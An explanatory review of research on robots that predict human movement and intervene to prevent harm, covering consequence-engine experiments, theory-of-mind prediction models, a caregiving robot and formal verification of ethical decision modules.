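| 2. Obedience | Obey and go to dangerous B | 1.00 | 0.08 | 1 | 0.83 |
| | Go to safe A | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1 | 0.25 |
| 3. Human safety | Continue to B | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.08 |
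| | Block the H-robot | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0 | 0.92 |
| 4. Human safety against an order | Obey and go to B | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.08 |
| | Block the H-robot | 1.00 | 0.92 | −1 | 0.17 |

In all four experiments, the robot took the option with the higher desirability. The results also support reading the 0.75 in the first line of the rule as a multiplier. If the layer subtracted 0.75 instead, blocking the H-robot in the third experiment could score at most 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. That is only 0.17 more than letting it walk into danger, so the layer would not have intervened.

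### A gap in the fourth experiment

Even with multiplication, the fourth experiment does not meet the 0.2 margin. Blocking the H-robot means disregarding the order, which subtracts 0.75 from the score. The A-robot's safety score cannot exceed 1, so blocking can score at most 0.25, while obeying the order scores 0.08. The difference is at most 0.17, and in the table it is 0.10. According to the formulas, the layer should have let the A-robot continue to B while the H-robot walked into danger, but Vanderelst and Winfield report that the A-robot stopped the H-robot.

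The 2016 preprint offers a possible explanation, because in it Vanderelst and Winfield measured the margin between the best option and the worst rather than the next best. In the fourth experiment, the A-robot could walk to the dangerous table itself. The H-robot would then stop 50 cm short and be safe, but the A-robot would be in danger and would have disregarded its order. This option scores 0.08 − 0.75 = −0.67, far enough below the best option to meet the margin easily.

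The third experiment also makes it seem likely that the code still compared the best option with the worst. If the A-robot can reach two good blocking points, both can score close to 1, so neither beats the next best option by 0.2. A strict comparison with the next best option would then prevent a rescue that the robot carried out. The code may instead have treated blocking as a delay in carrying out the order and scored it 0 instead of −1, which would also resolve the discrepancy in the fourth experiment.

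The difference affects dithering. If the layer compares the best option with the worst, one terrible option is enough to meet the margin, and the robot can still switch between two good options with almost equal scores. The e-puck dithered in this situation. The strict version would prevent this switching, but if two rescues scored the same from the outset, it would impose neither, and the robot would continue towards its original goal.

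The preprint also combined the scores differently. If the H-robot had given no order and was in no danger, the layer added the two robots' safety scores. Otherwise it used only the H-robot's safety score. Under this rule, every experiment met the margin except the second, which was not supposed to. In that experiment, the H-robot stood still and was equally safe whatever the A-robot did, so every option had the same score. The layer therefore did nothing, and the A-robot followed its order into danger.

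The two rules differ most when a rescue would destroy the A-robot. Suppose no one has given an order, and the A-robot can save the H-robot only by standing on the danger point. Under the 2016 rule, the rescue scores 0.92 + 0.08 = 1.00 and doing nothing scores 0.08, so the A-robot carries out the rescue. Under the 2017 rule, the H-robot is safe after the rescue, so only the A-robot's score of 0.08 counts. Doing nothing also scores 0.08, so the layer does not favor the rescue.

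The rule published in 2017 therefore does not always meet the requirement in Asimov's laws that a robot put human safety before its own survival. The third experiment could not show this, because blocking the H-robot barely reduced the A-robot's safety.

### A robot that cannot see where the person is going

In both Bristol set-ups, it was fairly easy to tell who was in danger, because the e-puck H-robot drove in a straight line and the NAO H-robot had only two possible destinations. Alvarez, Berge and colleagues (2017), master's students at the University of Bergen in Norway, removed this advantage in *Implementing Asimov's First Law of Robotics*. They built an ethical layer for a software robot in a grid of 15 by 15 tiles, some of which contained lava.

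The robot and the simulated human took turns, with the human moving first. Each could move one tile per turn, horizontally or vertically. The human took the shortest route to a goal that the robot did not know, even if the route led through lava. The robot could observe only which way the human was facing and how close the human was to the lava.

The direction alone was not enough, because a human on a zigzag path could end up in the lava without ever facing it from a distance. So the students added danger thresholds based on the number of tiles between the human and the lava. Six tiles counted as low danger, and four or fewer as high danger. With only one human to protect, the robot stepped in at low danger. In the illustrated run, it left its own route after the human's fourth move and blocked the way to the lava.

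An early warning mattered more here than in Bristol because the robot moved no faster than the human and could not catch up if it started late. It had to be near a tile on the human's route and reach that tile before the human did.

The students modelled a second scenario on a simulation by Dennis and colleagues, using a smaller grid with two humans. A human one tile from the lava was now in high danger, and a human two tiles away was in low danger. The robot went first to the human in greater danger. If both were in equal danger, it chose the one the program had checked last.

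This tie-break is arbitrary, but it gives the robot a definite choice, which the e-puck did not have. Unlike a coin toss, it makes the same human lose every tie as long as the program checks the humans in the same order. The robot also may not finish a rescue, because it can still turn back if the other human moves into high danger first. In the run that Alvarez and colleagues illustrate, the robot failed to save one of the two humans.

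The most revealing result came from a small change to the first scenario. The researchers reduced the lava to two tiles and moved the human's goal two tiles north, so that the human's path passed close to the lava but never crossed it. The robot still classified the human as in danger and tried to block the way, although the human would have arrived safely without help.

The Bristol trials had no comparable test of a near miss. Their H-robots were heading for the danger, standing still, or, in the control version of the fourth experiment, walking to a safe table. A robot that intervened whenever someone came near a hazard would have passed most of those tests.

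Alvarez and colleagues point out that the false alarm did not break Asimov's First Law, which forbids harm but not getting in people's way. Adding the Second Law would not have solved the problem, because if the human had ordered the robot to stop, it would still have predicted harm and put the rescue first.

Changing the threshold trades one mistake for another. If the robot waits until the human is closer to the lava, it obstructs fewer people on safe paths but starts some rescues too late. The students suggest letting the robot watch the human for a while before acting, which might help it recognise a safe route. But watching would take time, and a robot no faster than the human has little to spare.

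The students ran both scenarios many times with different starting positions and lava tiles, but they do not report how often the robot succeeded or raised a false alarm. Their study is useful mainly because it shows how the rule can go wrong. It leaves out self-sacrifice, because the robot's route planner always avoided lava. The students propose a future version in which the robot could stand on a lava tile to keep the human off it.

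### Robots in place of people

No human took part in these tests, and every rescue depended on a reflex that the experimenters had built into the proxy human. The e-puck H-robot turned away from obstacles, the NAO H-robot stopped within 50 cm of the A-robot, and the simulated human could not enter an occupied tile, so the A-robot only had to get in the way. A person might step around it, push past it or trip over it. In the NAO experiments, the A-robot also walked away once the H-robot had stopped. A person might wait for it to leave and then carry on towards the danger.

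The e-puck, NAO and grid-world robots dealt only with dangers that the experimenters had defined in advance. For example, the experimenters designated an ordinary table as dangerous and a type of tile as lava. Winfield told Elektor that a practical ethical robot was "still a long way ahead" and named accurate sensors as one of the hard problems.

In the NAO experiments, neither robot could reach the danger, because their collision detection stopped them 50 cm from either table, where the safety formula gives a score of 0.92. The ethical layer did not account for this when it predicted that a robot would reach a table, so it calculated a score of 0.08 for a place where no robot could stand. This does not affect the test of the layer's choices, but the predicted harm that the A-robot acted to prevent could not have happened.

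Sharkey objects to calling robots "ethical" or "moral" when their behaviour often has more to do with safety. Her objection fits most of these trials, since the A-robot could have used the same distances and the same rule to stop a runaway trolley instead of the H-robot. The fourth NAO experiment comes closest to a moral conflict, because the A-robot had to delay obeying an order so that it could protect the one who gave it. But the experimenters had decided in advance whether obedience or protection should take priority.

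The robots also moved unrealistically slowly. An adult walks at roughly 1.4 m per second, more than 40 times as fast as the NAO H-robot and about 17 times as fast as the A-robot that had to intercept it. The H-robot moved 3 cm between two updates of the ethical layer, while a person would have covered nearly half the length of the arena in that time.

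## How can a robot tell what a person is about to do?

A robot cannot observe a person's intentions, so it must predict her movements from a model of her. The simplest model extends her current path in a straight line. More complex models infer where she is going, simulate her as if she were the robot, or learn from records of how people behave. Each model makes assumptions about people, and when those are wrong, the robot gets in the way of someone who is safe or fails to protect someone in danger.

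A robot that predicts other agents in any of these ways has a simple artificial theory of mind. Psychologists use the term for people's ability to understand others by what they believe, want and intend. *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics* (2026) traces the robotic version to a 2002 paper by Brian Scassellati, whose humanoid robot Cog could find faces, track eyes and tell living things from objects. Winfield uses a narrower working definition, the ability "to explain and predict the actions" of oneself and others. A robot can meet that definition without any record of what the other agent knows. This is a serious gap near a hazard, because a person's need for help depends largely on whether she has seen the danger.

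### Extending the current path

The first Bristol robots used a straight-line model, which roboticists also call ballistic because it treats a person like a thrown ball. The robot needs only the person's position and velocity, so the prediction takes little computation, but the model fails when the person chooses to turn or stop.

The corridor experiment in *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots* measured how much such predictions can help. One e-puck with a consequence engine had to travel 2 m along a corridor while five others drove around with only obstacle avoidance. The robot counted as in danger whenever another came within 22 cm. The experimenters then repeated each run from the same starting positions with the engine switched off, so that the robot drove straight for its goal and swerved only when its infrared sensors detected something. They made this comparison 54 times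 with real robots and 88 times in simulation.

| Average per run | Real, no engine | Real, with engine | Simulated, no engine | Simulated, with engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time in danger | 25.2% | 2.0% | 22.3% | 0.3% |
| Distance travelled | 1.93 m | 2.65 m | 1.93 m | 2.45 m |
| Time to reach the goal | 19.6 s | 31.6 s | 25.3 s | 35.8 s |

The engine cut the real robot's time in danger by about 92%, but the robot drove 37% further and took 61% longer. Winfield later summarised the result by saying that the likelihood of another robot entering the safety radius "falls to zero", which is nearly true of the simulated runs but not of the real ones.

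These were ideal conditions for prediction. The five other robots drove straight until they met an obstacle, and the engine contained an exact copy of their controller, so it could also predict how they would turn away from the walls and from each other. Blum and colleagues defend the simple proxies by pointing out that a few rules can describe how people behave on a pavement or in a panicking crowd. They also call for future models that include human intentions. Their experiment shows that prediction makes a robot much safer when its model of the others is correct, but not how quickly the benefit disappears when the model is wrong.

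### Two robots that predict each other

Only one robot in the corridor experiment made predictions. Robohub's *the pedestrian experiment* describes how Mathias Schmerling of the Humboldt University of Berlin adapted the code to find out what happens when two robots predict each other's movements. The robots approached each other like pedestrians on a pavement, and each had a consequence engine that predicted the other's path by extending it in a straight line.

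In four of five runs, the two robots passed smoothly, usually because one predicted the collision first and turned aside. In the fifth, both turned at the same moment and into each other's way, because each had predicted that the other would keep going straight. They got past each other after a brief "dance" of the kind people do in a narrow passage.

Blum and colleagues had expected two such engines to swing back and forth, and thought noise would probably end the deadlock. Winfield and Blackmore (2021), in *Experiments in Artificial Culture*, describe this back-and-forth "dance" as happening one time in five. With only five runs, the true rate could be from about 1% to 70%.

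Each robot could instead model the other as having an engine of its own, but this would take far too much computing power. In a 10-second simulation, the other robot's engine would run 20 times and simulate 300 seconds of movement each time, or 6,000 seconds in total. For 30 possible actions, that comes to 180,000 seconds. At 600 times real time, the calculation would take 5 minutes instead of half a second. The simulated engine would also need its own model of the first robot, and at some level the programmer would still have to stop adding engines and assume straight-line movement.

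### Inferring a goal from heading or gaze

A robot that knows where a person is going can predict turns that it would miss if it assumed the person would keep walking straight. To work out the destination, it needs a list of places the person might be going, and it assumes that people face their destination and take a sensible route. The NAO trials used only two tables as possible destinations. In a kitchen, the sink, the bin and the back door may all lie in the same direction, so the robot may not be able to tell which one the person is heading for.

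A robot can also infer a goal from the route an agent takes. Winfield describes an experiment he ran with Vanderelst in which one robot watched another drive to a destination, then simulated the routes that different goals would have produced and compared them with the one it had observed. When an obstacle had forced the observed robot into a detour, the observer ignored it and later drove straight to the destination. When the observed robot had made a detour although the direct way was open, the observer inferred that the turning point was also a goal and went there first. This reasoning works only if the observed agent normally takes the shortest route. If a person goes the long way because she hasn't noticed the short one, the robot would wrongly infer that she had another goal.

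Gaze can also indicate what a person has noticed. *Minimally-intrusive Navigation in Dense Crowds with Integrated Macro and Micro-level Dynamics* (2023) describes a robot that assumes a pedestrian has noticed it if it is within 60 degrees of her line of sight, or within a set range of the direction her body faces. If three people walk side by side and one looks away, the robot expects only the other two to make room. But this rule only tests whether she could have seen the robot, and someone deep in thought may look straight at a robot, or a hole, and not notice it.

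Gaze is also hard to measure from a moving robot. *Vision-Based Human Awareness Estimation for Enhanced Safety and Efficiency of AMRs* (2026) reports that no published system had yet used a warehouse robot's own camera to judge from people's gaze whether they were aware of the robot, and then used that judgment to steer.

### Simulating the other as oneself

A robot with a consequence engine already has a detailed model of one agent, itself, and can run that model from another agent's position. Two psychological theories suggest that people do something similar. According to the simulation theory of mind, we predict what others will do by imagining ourselves in their place. Its rival, called "theory theory", holds that we apply general rules about how people behave.

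The simulation theory of cognition, which the Bristol group took from Germund Hesslow's work, is broader. It holds that thinking uses the same brain processes as perceiving and acting, but without moving the body. An imagined action evokes the sensations it would produce, and these prompt the next imagined action. On this theory, someone deciding whether to step over a puddle imagines the step and its result using much the same brain processes as if she were taking it.

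Vanderelst and Winfield based the ethical layer on this theory because they wanted an alternative to earlier designs, which used formal logic to check a robot's behaviour against ethical constraints. Applying a rule about harm requires predicting what each action will lead to, and a simulation does this directly. They also cite the suggestion that people understand each other's emotions through mental simulation. A robot could in principle simulate how a person would feel about being blocked, though none of the Bristol robots did.

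The model of the human may be the hardest part of the ethical layer to build, but it arguably needs to be only as complex as the robot and its job require. The nursing robot RIBA, for example, uses a model of the human body to estimate whether a person is comfortable while it lifts her from a bed. The model does not need to include where she plans to go afterwards.

The link between the theory and the experiments is fairly loose. Winfield acknowledges that he recognised the experiments as work on theory of mind only after they were done, and that he chose simulation theory because engineers can build it, not because he thinks the rival theory is wrong. The ethical robots were also hybrids that simulated themselves in detail but predicted the proxy humans' movements with the straight-line rule.

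A robot that simulates another agent as "like me" assumes that the agent has a similar body, senses and habits. This is safe between two e-puck robots. Winfield compares the general problem to understanding a partner and understanding a cat. A person can step over a ball that a wheeled robot would have to drive around, so the robot may predict a detour that the person has no reason to make.

### A caregiving robot that simulates what a person can see

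Zapata, Pérez and colleagues (2024), in *Guessing human intentions to avoid dangerous situations in caregiving robots*, applied the "like me" approach to people. Their wheeled robot, Shadow, watches someone cross a room towards a couch while a ball lies on the floor in between. Shadow has a camera and a laser scanner but no loudspeaker, and its only action is to drive to an object it can see. It works in four steps:

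1. The robot lists the objects in the person's field of view and treats each one as a possible destination. In this system, an intention is a link between a person and an object.
2. For each destination, it plans the route it would take itself, using a map that contains only what the person can see. Because it cannot tell how far up or down she is looking, it repeats this for several vertical gaze angles.
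3. It replays each route in the full scene, including the objects missing from her map. If the simulated person hits something, the robot marks the intention as dangerous.
4. For each dangerous intention, it simulates driving to every visible object and runs the person's walk again with itself in the new position. If the collision disappears, it carries out that move.

The second and third steps give the simulated person a false belief. The ball is not on her map, so she plans her route as if the floor were clear. The fourth step works because Shadow is much larger than the ball. Once Shadow stands beside the ball, the simulated person sees Shadow and walks around both.

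Zapata and colleagues first ran 180 simulations with different starting positions for the robot, the ball and the person. They discarded 13 in which the robot detected no intention. In the remaining 167, the robot missed no danger, but nearly four in ten of its alarms were false. The published percentages correspond to about 54 real dangers, 34 false alarms and 79 safe walks in which the robot correctly raised no alarm. Zapata and colleagues attribute the false alarms to laser noise and to the inaccurate shapes that represented the person and the obstacles in the robot's simulator. They also report that when the robot detected a collision, it found a way to prevent it only 85% of the time.

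The perfect detection rate depends on leaving out the discarded runs. The simulated person was walking to the couch in all 180 runs, so the robot missed the person's intention in 13 of them. If all 13 walks had been dangerous, the robot would have detected 54 of 67 dangers, or 81%.

After detecting a danger, the robot needed 0.75 seconds on average to find an action. The simulated person, who walked at 0.5 m per second, covered 37 cm in that time. An adult at a normal pace would cover about a metre. The number of simulations grows quickly in a busier room. With three people, ten objects, three possible actions and five gaze angles, the robot would need 3 × 10 × 3 × 5 = 450 simulations before it started looking for a solution. Zapata and colleagues suggest testing the most likely intentions first, based on the person's habits, and stopping as soon as one action works.

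They then tested the robot with people, which the Bristol and Bergen groups had not done. Six volunteers steered the simulated person with a joystick, through a camera view that hid the ball. All six went around the ball after the robot came into view. In a real room, five people walked towards a chair while reading a sheet of paper, with a backpack in their way. Shadow moved next to the backpack every time. The walkers were surprised to varying degrees, but all carried on to the chair.

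These trials are better evidence than the Bristol ones that blocking works on people, who have no built-in reflex to stop. But they are poor evidence that the robot can tell who needs help. The five walkers presumably knew the backpack was there, since the experimenters had told them to ignore it, yet the robot treated them as unaware because its designers assumed that people always take the risky path. Zapata and colleagues also report no walks without the robot, so we cannot tell whether anyone would have tripped.

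### Learning a predictor from data

Engineers can train a program on examples of people's behaviour instead of writing down assumptions about them. In *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), Rabinowitz and colleagues had one simulated agent learn to predict others by watching them. *Enhancing Robot Assistive Behaviour with Reinforcement Learning and Theory of Mind* (2024) describes how the intentions of a person working alongside a robot can be predicted by recurrent neural networks, which process observations in order. A learned predictor can pick up cues that engineers might not think to list, such as a slight slowing before a turn.

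A predictor trained on recordings of people relies on new people in new places behaving like those recorded. This is a particular problem for rescues because accidents are rare. If one person in a thousand falls into a hole, a predictor that always forecasts safety is right 99.9% of the time but useless for preventing harm.

A predictor can also get the right answer without tracking what the person knows. Psychologists check for this in children with the false-belief task, which Wimmer and Perner introduced in 1983. In one version, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". A child who understands false beliefs will say that this person expects chocolate, even though the child knows the bag contains popcorn.

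*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reviews studies that gave false-belief tasks to language models. In a 2024 study by Kosinski, GPT-4 solved about as many tasks as six-year-olds do. An assistant had written forty new tasks for the study so that the model could not have memorised them. Ullman (2023) had made small changes to the standard tasks. In one, the bag of popcorn was transparent, so the person could see what was inside. GPT-3.5 passed many of the original tasks but often answered as if the person still held a false belief after the change had removed it.

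Both models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The transparent bag is still a good test for a rescue robot, because the robot also has to work out what a person has seen. Two women may walk towards the hole at the same speed, one looking at it and the other at her phone, and only the one looking at her phone needs help.

### Tests in which the robot has to act

Answering a question about a person's belief is easier than deciding whether to do something about it. *MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tests the ability to make that decision in simulated homes. In its example, a man called David has a false belief about where an apple is. The robot should do nothing while this makes no difference to him, but should fetch the apple from the refrigerator when he looks for it and cannot find it.

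The test is well designed because a robot cannot do well by helping all the time. It has to choose the right moment to help and otherwise not intervene, all as events unfold. MindPower, the earlier benchmark that Zhang and colleagues started from, showed the model a complete video first. When Zhang and colleagues applied vision-language models, which process images and text together, directly to the new test, the models intervened correctly less than 12.05% of the time and scored below 3.80% for task accuracy. Zhang and colleagues' own system, MindClaw, keeps a table that separates facts about the home from what each person believes, along with rules for when to reason and when to act. It reached 36.63% and 14.36% on the same measures, so it still got most cases wrong.

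MindHelper's rule for when to help would not be safe near a hole, because the robot waits until a false belief interferes with what the person is doing. David loses only a few seconds searching, but someone who doesn't know about a hole may make no visible mistake until she falls in.

In *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*, Kolb, Garg and colleagues (2026) try to identify a false belief before it causes trouble. In their main test, a simulated person leaves a tidy house and returns to find that her children have moved most of the objects. She walks through the house for about a minute while a robot follows her.

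The robot keeps one map of where objects are and another of where a person thinks they are. Whenever it sees her, it estimates which objects are in her field of view with no wall in between, and updates their positions on her map. If it loses sight of her, it estimates the path she probably took. It compares the two maps to find what she has missed. A language model then selects the objects she needs for her next activity, such as cooking, and the robot tells her about them.

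The simulator records what the person could see, so Kolb and colleagues can check the robot's estimate of her beliefs against a known answer. In a trial run in which no objects moved, the estimate was off by less than 25 cm per object. They also ran the software on a real Stretch robot, but measured its accuracy only in simulation.

The simulated person notices everything in her field of view, which real people do not. The robot also estimates where she is looking from her hips and shoulders, because head direction is hard to measure from across a room. If she walks towards a hole while looking at her phone, her hips and shoulders still face the hole, so the robot would record that she has seen it. Kolb and colleagues' assumption that people see what is in front of them would therefore lead to missed rescues, whereas Shadow's designers assumed that people overlook hazards, which leads to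 unnecessary rescues.

### When the person has already seen the hazard

Suppose a woman is walking along a pavement at 1.4 m per second. She noticed the hole from 10 m away and plans to step around it at the last moment. A robot comes around a corner when she is 5 m from the edge, so it never saw her notice the hole. What it does next depends on its model of her:

| Model | Prediction | Robot's response |
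|---|---|---|
| Straight line | She will walk into the hole | Blocks her |
| Goal from heading | She is going to a bus stop beyond the hole | Depends on whether the robot assumes that her route avoids the hole |
| "Like me", with several gaze angles | She will fall in if she is looking up and go around if she is looking down | Blocks her, because one of the simulated walks is dangerous |
| Learned from other pedestrians | She will go around, as most people do | Leaves her alone |
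| Map of what she has seen | The hole is in view, so she knows about it | Leaves her alone |

The last two models give the right response here, but they would also leave her alone if she were looking at her phone. The straight-line model would save her in that case, but it would obstruct her in this one. If the two walks look the same to the robot, no model can distinguish them from a single observation.

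The robot can gather more evidence as she gets closer. *Humanoid Factors* (2026) describes an approach that treats a person's goals and beliefs as hidden variables, which the robot keeps estimating from her actions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that eight in ten people who approach the hole have seen it. By the time they are 2 m from the edge, six of those eight have slowed down or turned, while the two who haven't seen it are still walking straight. If she hasn't slowed down or turned by then, the probability that she needs help has risen from 20% to 50%, because two of the four people still walking straight haven't seen the hole.

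On the Bristol scale, a fall scores 10 and a collision 4. When the robot first sees the woman, the probability that she will fall is 0.2, so the expected harm of leaving her alone is 0.2 × 10 = 2, and a collision would be worse. When she is 2 m from the edge, the probability is 0.5 and the expected harm is 5, so a collision becomes the better option. But she is now only 1.4 seconds from the edge, and Shadow needed about half that time to find an action. This woman also meant all along to turn at the last moment, so the robot would bump into her unnecessarily.

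The robot could instead warn the woman and listen for her reply. In some of the Bristol experiments, the ethical robot called out "danger!" to the proxy human. If the proxy answered "ok, understood", the robot changed its model of the proxy from "irresponsible" to "responsible" and let it continue towards the danger. From 5 m away, the woman has about 3.6 seconds to hear a warning and reply. The proxy's replies were programmed, but a person wearing headphones may not respond even though she has seen the hole, and someone absorbed in her phone may say "ok" without looking up. The robot would still have to watch whether she slows down or turns.

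## Can the robot's ethical choices be proved correct and explained?

Computer scientists have proved that versions of the consequence engine always choose the action they predict will do the least harm, but no one has yet proved that those predictions are accurate. People can also check a choice afterwards if the robot has recorded what it predicted and which rule it applied.

### What model checking adds to testing

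A robot that behaves correctly in one test may still go wrong on the next run. Model checking explores every possible run of a program to prove that a stated property always holds.

Suppose a program receives the answers to three yes/no questions: is there a hole ahead, is someone walking towards it, and is the way to that person clear? There are 2³ = 8 possible sets of answers. A model checker runs the program with one set and checks the property at every step. It then goes back to the last point where the input could have been different, tries the other answer, and repeats this until it has covered all eight sets. If the property fails, the checker reports that run, called a counterexample, so the engineer can see how the failure happened. If the property never fails, the engineer has a proof that the model M satisfies the property φ, which logicians write as M ⊨ φ.

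The method needs a finite number of cases. A distance in metres can take infinitely many values, so engineers have to replace it with something coarser, such as squares on a grid or a choice between "near" and "far". Someone also has to write down φ, and the checker cannot verify that φ is the right property to prove.

### The engine as a pair of filters

The consequence engine on the e-puck ran in Python, but the model checker that Dennis and colleagues used works on Java programs. So they rewrote the engine and replaced the original if-then rule with a filter. The new engine needs the predicted outcomes of each action, a severity score for each outcome, and a priority order for those affected, which here puts humans before the robot.

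For each action, the engine adds up the severity of everything it predicts for the humans, and it keeps only the actions with the lowest total. It then does the same for the robot, using only the actions that are left. In symbols, let A be a set of actions and S_h(a) the total severity for party h if the robot takes action a. The filter is

best(h, A) = {a ∈ A : S_h(a) ≤ S_h(a′) for every a′ ∈ A}

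and the engine's output is best(robot, best(human, A)).

The table shows the filter applied to an invented case in which two people are walking towards the hole and the robot can reach only one of them. As before, a collision scores 4 and a fall scores 10.

| Action | Predicted outcomes | Humans' total | Robot's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still | Both people fall | 20 | 0 |
| Drive away | Both people fall | 20 | 0 |
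| Block the person on the left | One collision, one person falls | 14 | 4 |
| Block the person on the right | One collision, one person falls, and the collision knocks the robot into the hole | 14 | 14 |

The human filter removes "stand still" and "drive away", because 14 is lower than 20. The robot filter then removes "block the person on the right", because 4 is lower than 14. If several actions had passed both filters, the robot's ordinary controller would have chosen the one that ended closest to its goal.

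### Two humans on a 5 by 5 grid

Dennis and colleagues first checked the engine together with a simulated robot and its surroundings. They put the hole in the centre of a 5 by 5 grid, with the robot and two humans in a column along one side. At each step the robot could move in a straight line to any square, and each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

The model checker proved that the robot always reached its goal. It could not prove that the humans never fell, because in some runs the hole lay between the robot and a human, and the robot could not reach the human without falling in itself. The researchers then checked a narrower property: if a human is in danger and the robot has a safe path to that human, the human never falls. This held for both humans.

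That result was better than they had reason to expect, because when both humans moved at once, the robot should sometimes have had to abandon one it could have reached. But whenever this happened, the hole was already between the robot and Human 2, so Human 2 did not count as reachable.

To find out how often this mattered, the researchers exported the model to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. Human 1 never fell, and Human 2 fell with a probability of 0.71875 (23/32).

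The robot's first move explains the difference. The robot could not detect any danger until a human had moved at least once, so it began by heading for its goal. The hole blocked the direct route, and the robot always went to the same far corner, the closest it could safely get, which put the hole between it and Human 2. Dennis and colleagues note that the result would have been different if the robot had chosen at random among safe squares equally far from the hole.

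We can therefore infer very little about real robots from the figure of 0.71875. The e-puck needed several seconds to reach anyone, whereas the grid robot could cross the whole arena in one step. The proxy humans in Bristol also drove steadily towards the hole instead of moving at random.

However, the first move exposes a weakness in the engine, which evaluates only one action at a time. It allowed the move to the corner because the move itself harmed nobody, even though it made a later rescue impossible.

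### The engine by itself

For the second verification, Dennis and colleagues removed the grid and checked only the engine. They gave it four unnamed actions. For each action, a test program randomly set whether the human would fall into the hole, whether the robot would, and whether each would be in a collision. These 16 yes/no outcomes have 2¹⁶ = 65,536 combinations, and the model checker explored all of them.

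It proved that if the engine selects an action after which it predicts a human will fall, it predicts the same for every other action. It also proved that if the engine selects an action that would put the robot in the hole, every other action would either do the same or lead to the human falling or colliding with something.

No number of trials could establish this, because trials cover only the situations that the experimenters create. But the theorem is about the robot's choice given its predictions, so it holds even when those predictions are false. The robot in the Bergen simulation that blocked a person on a safe route past the lava could have satisfied such a theorem, because it expected harm and took an action that it expected to prevent that harm.

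The theorem also depends on how the test program counts people. For each action, it reported at most one fall and one collision for "the human". Dennis and colleagues made the engine add up outcomes partly so that it would minimise the number of people harmed. With the scores in the table, an action that bumps into three people scores 12, while an action that lets one person fall scores 10. If the simulator reported each person's outcome separately, the engine would let that person fall even though it had an alternative in which nobody fell, and the theorem would be false. An engineer could fix this by scoring a fall much higher, but would first have to decide how many bumps are as bad as one fall, or decide that no number of bumps is as bad.

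Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their language allows no exceptions to the human-first ranking, even to save the robot from destruction, and treats an outcome as equally bad in all circumstances. They expect this to be too simple for a robot in a home, which may have to weigh a person's privacy against the need to report a problem. The designers also have to set the priorities in advance, because the engine cannot work them out.

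Another limitation is that the researchers checked a Java version of the engine, which they had written in less than a week, and not the Python program that drove the e-puck. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* explains that the Java version replaced the e-puck's weighted sum with logical comparisons of how severe an outcome was and who suffered it. A bug in the Python program could therefore have gone undetected.

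### A decision module built for checking

Bremner, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *On Proactive, Transparent, and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, tried to close this gap by designing the robot's software so that a model checker could check it. They rebuilt the ethical layer for the NAO robots and kept Asimov's laws as a test case, but stressed that they did not consider the laws a workable code of ethics.

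The new layer is proactive, meaning it can propose its own actions. It first simulates the tasks the robot's controller suggests. If they all leave the human too close to danger, a planner adds the earliest point on the human's expected path that the robot can reach in time, and two points further along. The e-puck's controller had to propose every possible move from the start, which is practical only in a small arena.

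The earlier NAO layer had combined all its scores into a single number. Bremner and colleagues replaced this with a series of questions about each pair of tasks:

1. Which task keeps the human further from danger?
2. If a human has given an order, which task comes closer to carrying it out?
3. Which task keeps the robot further from danger?
4. If the human is still far from danger, which task gives the robot more time to wait at the interception point? If the human is close, which task involves less walking?

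The module moves to the next question only when the previous one favors neither task. It ignores small differences if both tasks are good enough. In most of the experiments, for example, it treated any two tasks that kept the human at least 1.5 m from the danger as equally safe. Because the module considers the questions in sequence, a penalty for disobeying an order can no longer cancel out the benefit of a rescue, as it could in the 2017 formula.

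The robot again behaved as Asimov's laws require in the four situations from the earlier NAO experiments. Bremner and colleagues describe one representative trial for each, so these trials provide little evidence of reliability. A fifth experiment added the fourth question. The robot had previously misjudged its travel time and met the H-robot from the side. It now chose a point further along the path, where it would have longer to wait, and arrived directly in the H-robot's way, but much closer to the danger.

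### From under a minute to three days

Bremner and colleagues wrote the module in BDIPython, a Python library they developed for programs that reason from explicit beliefs and rules. A translator automatically converted the module's rules into a model for the checker. Automatic translation ties the model more closely to the robot's real software than a rewrite by hand would, but the checker still works on a model and treats the distance calculations as external inputs.

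With two tasks to choose from, the model had 1,192 states, and the checker proved each of the three laws in under a minute. With three tasks, the researchers gave up after a week.

The number of possible inputs grows quickly with the number of tasks. Comparing one pair of tasks involves three questions with three possible answers each (one is better, the other is better, or neither) and two questions with two possible answers each, so there are 3³ × 2² = 108 combinations. The human may or may not be close to danger, which doubles the number to 216. With three tasks there are three pairs, so the number rises to 2 × 108³, or about 2.5 million.

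Many of these combinations are impossible in the real world. For example, the test program could report that task 1 was safer than task 2, task 2 safer than task 3, and task 3 safer than task 1. No task is then the safest, so the module selects none. When the researchers tried to prove that the robot always ends up with a task, the checker soon found a counterexample of this kind.

They then changed the test program to leave out circular rankings, since real distances cannot form them. The checker now proved all three laws for three tasks, taking 64 to 76 hours for each and covering about 1.7 million states. It also proved in about three days that the robot always selects a task.

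These proofs rest on the added assumptions, which Bremner and colleagues support with informal proofs in a supplement. They also assume there that no two tasks ever have exactly the same distance or time. If two tasks tied on every question, neither would beat the other, and the module would select nothing. Exact ties are rare when a camera system measures positions, but even near ties caused a lot of trouble in the two-human e-puck trials.

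The proofs also cover only three tasks, but the robot in the rescue experiments compared five (two tables and three interception points). Bremner and colleagues consider three sufficient because the planner adds three. The result very probably extends to five, since the module compares tasks in pairs and the chosen task has to beat every other. But the checker did not verify the five-task case, which would produce more than 10²⁰ combinations without the added assumptions.

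The group calls its robot the first formally verified ethical robot, but a footnote limits the claim to "a simple laboratory test scenario". They concede that in an unpredictable world "we cannot show that an agent always does the right thing", only that it acts for the right reasons, given what it believes.

### Proving the wrong rule

A robot can follow its rules perfectly and still behave badly because the rules are wrong. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a smart home from their own work that would not evacuate during a fire.

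The home's software followed the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology about actions with both good and bad effects. One of its conditions forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one. The developers gave people's safety a value of 10 and switched-on lights a value of −1, because lights use electricity. At night, people needed the lights on to see their way out of the house. The lights were therefore a bad effect used as the means to a good one, so the software ruled out the evacuation even though its total value was 9.

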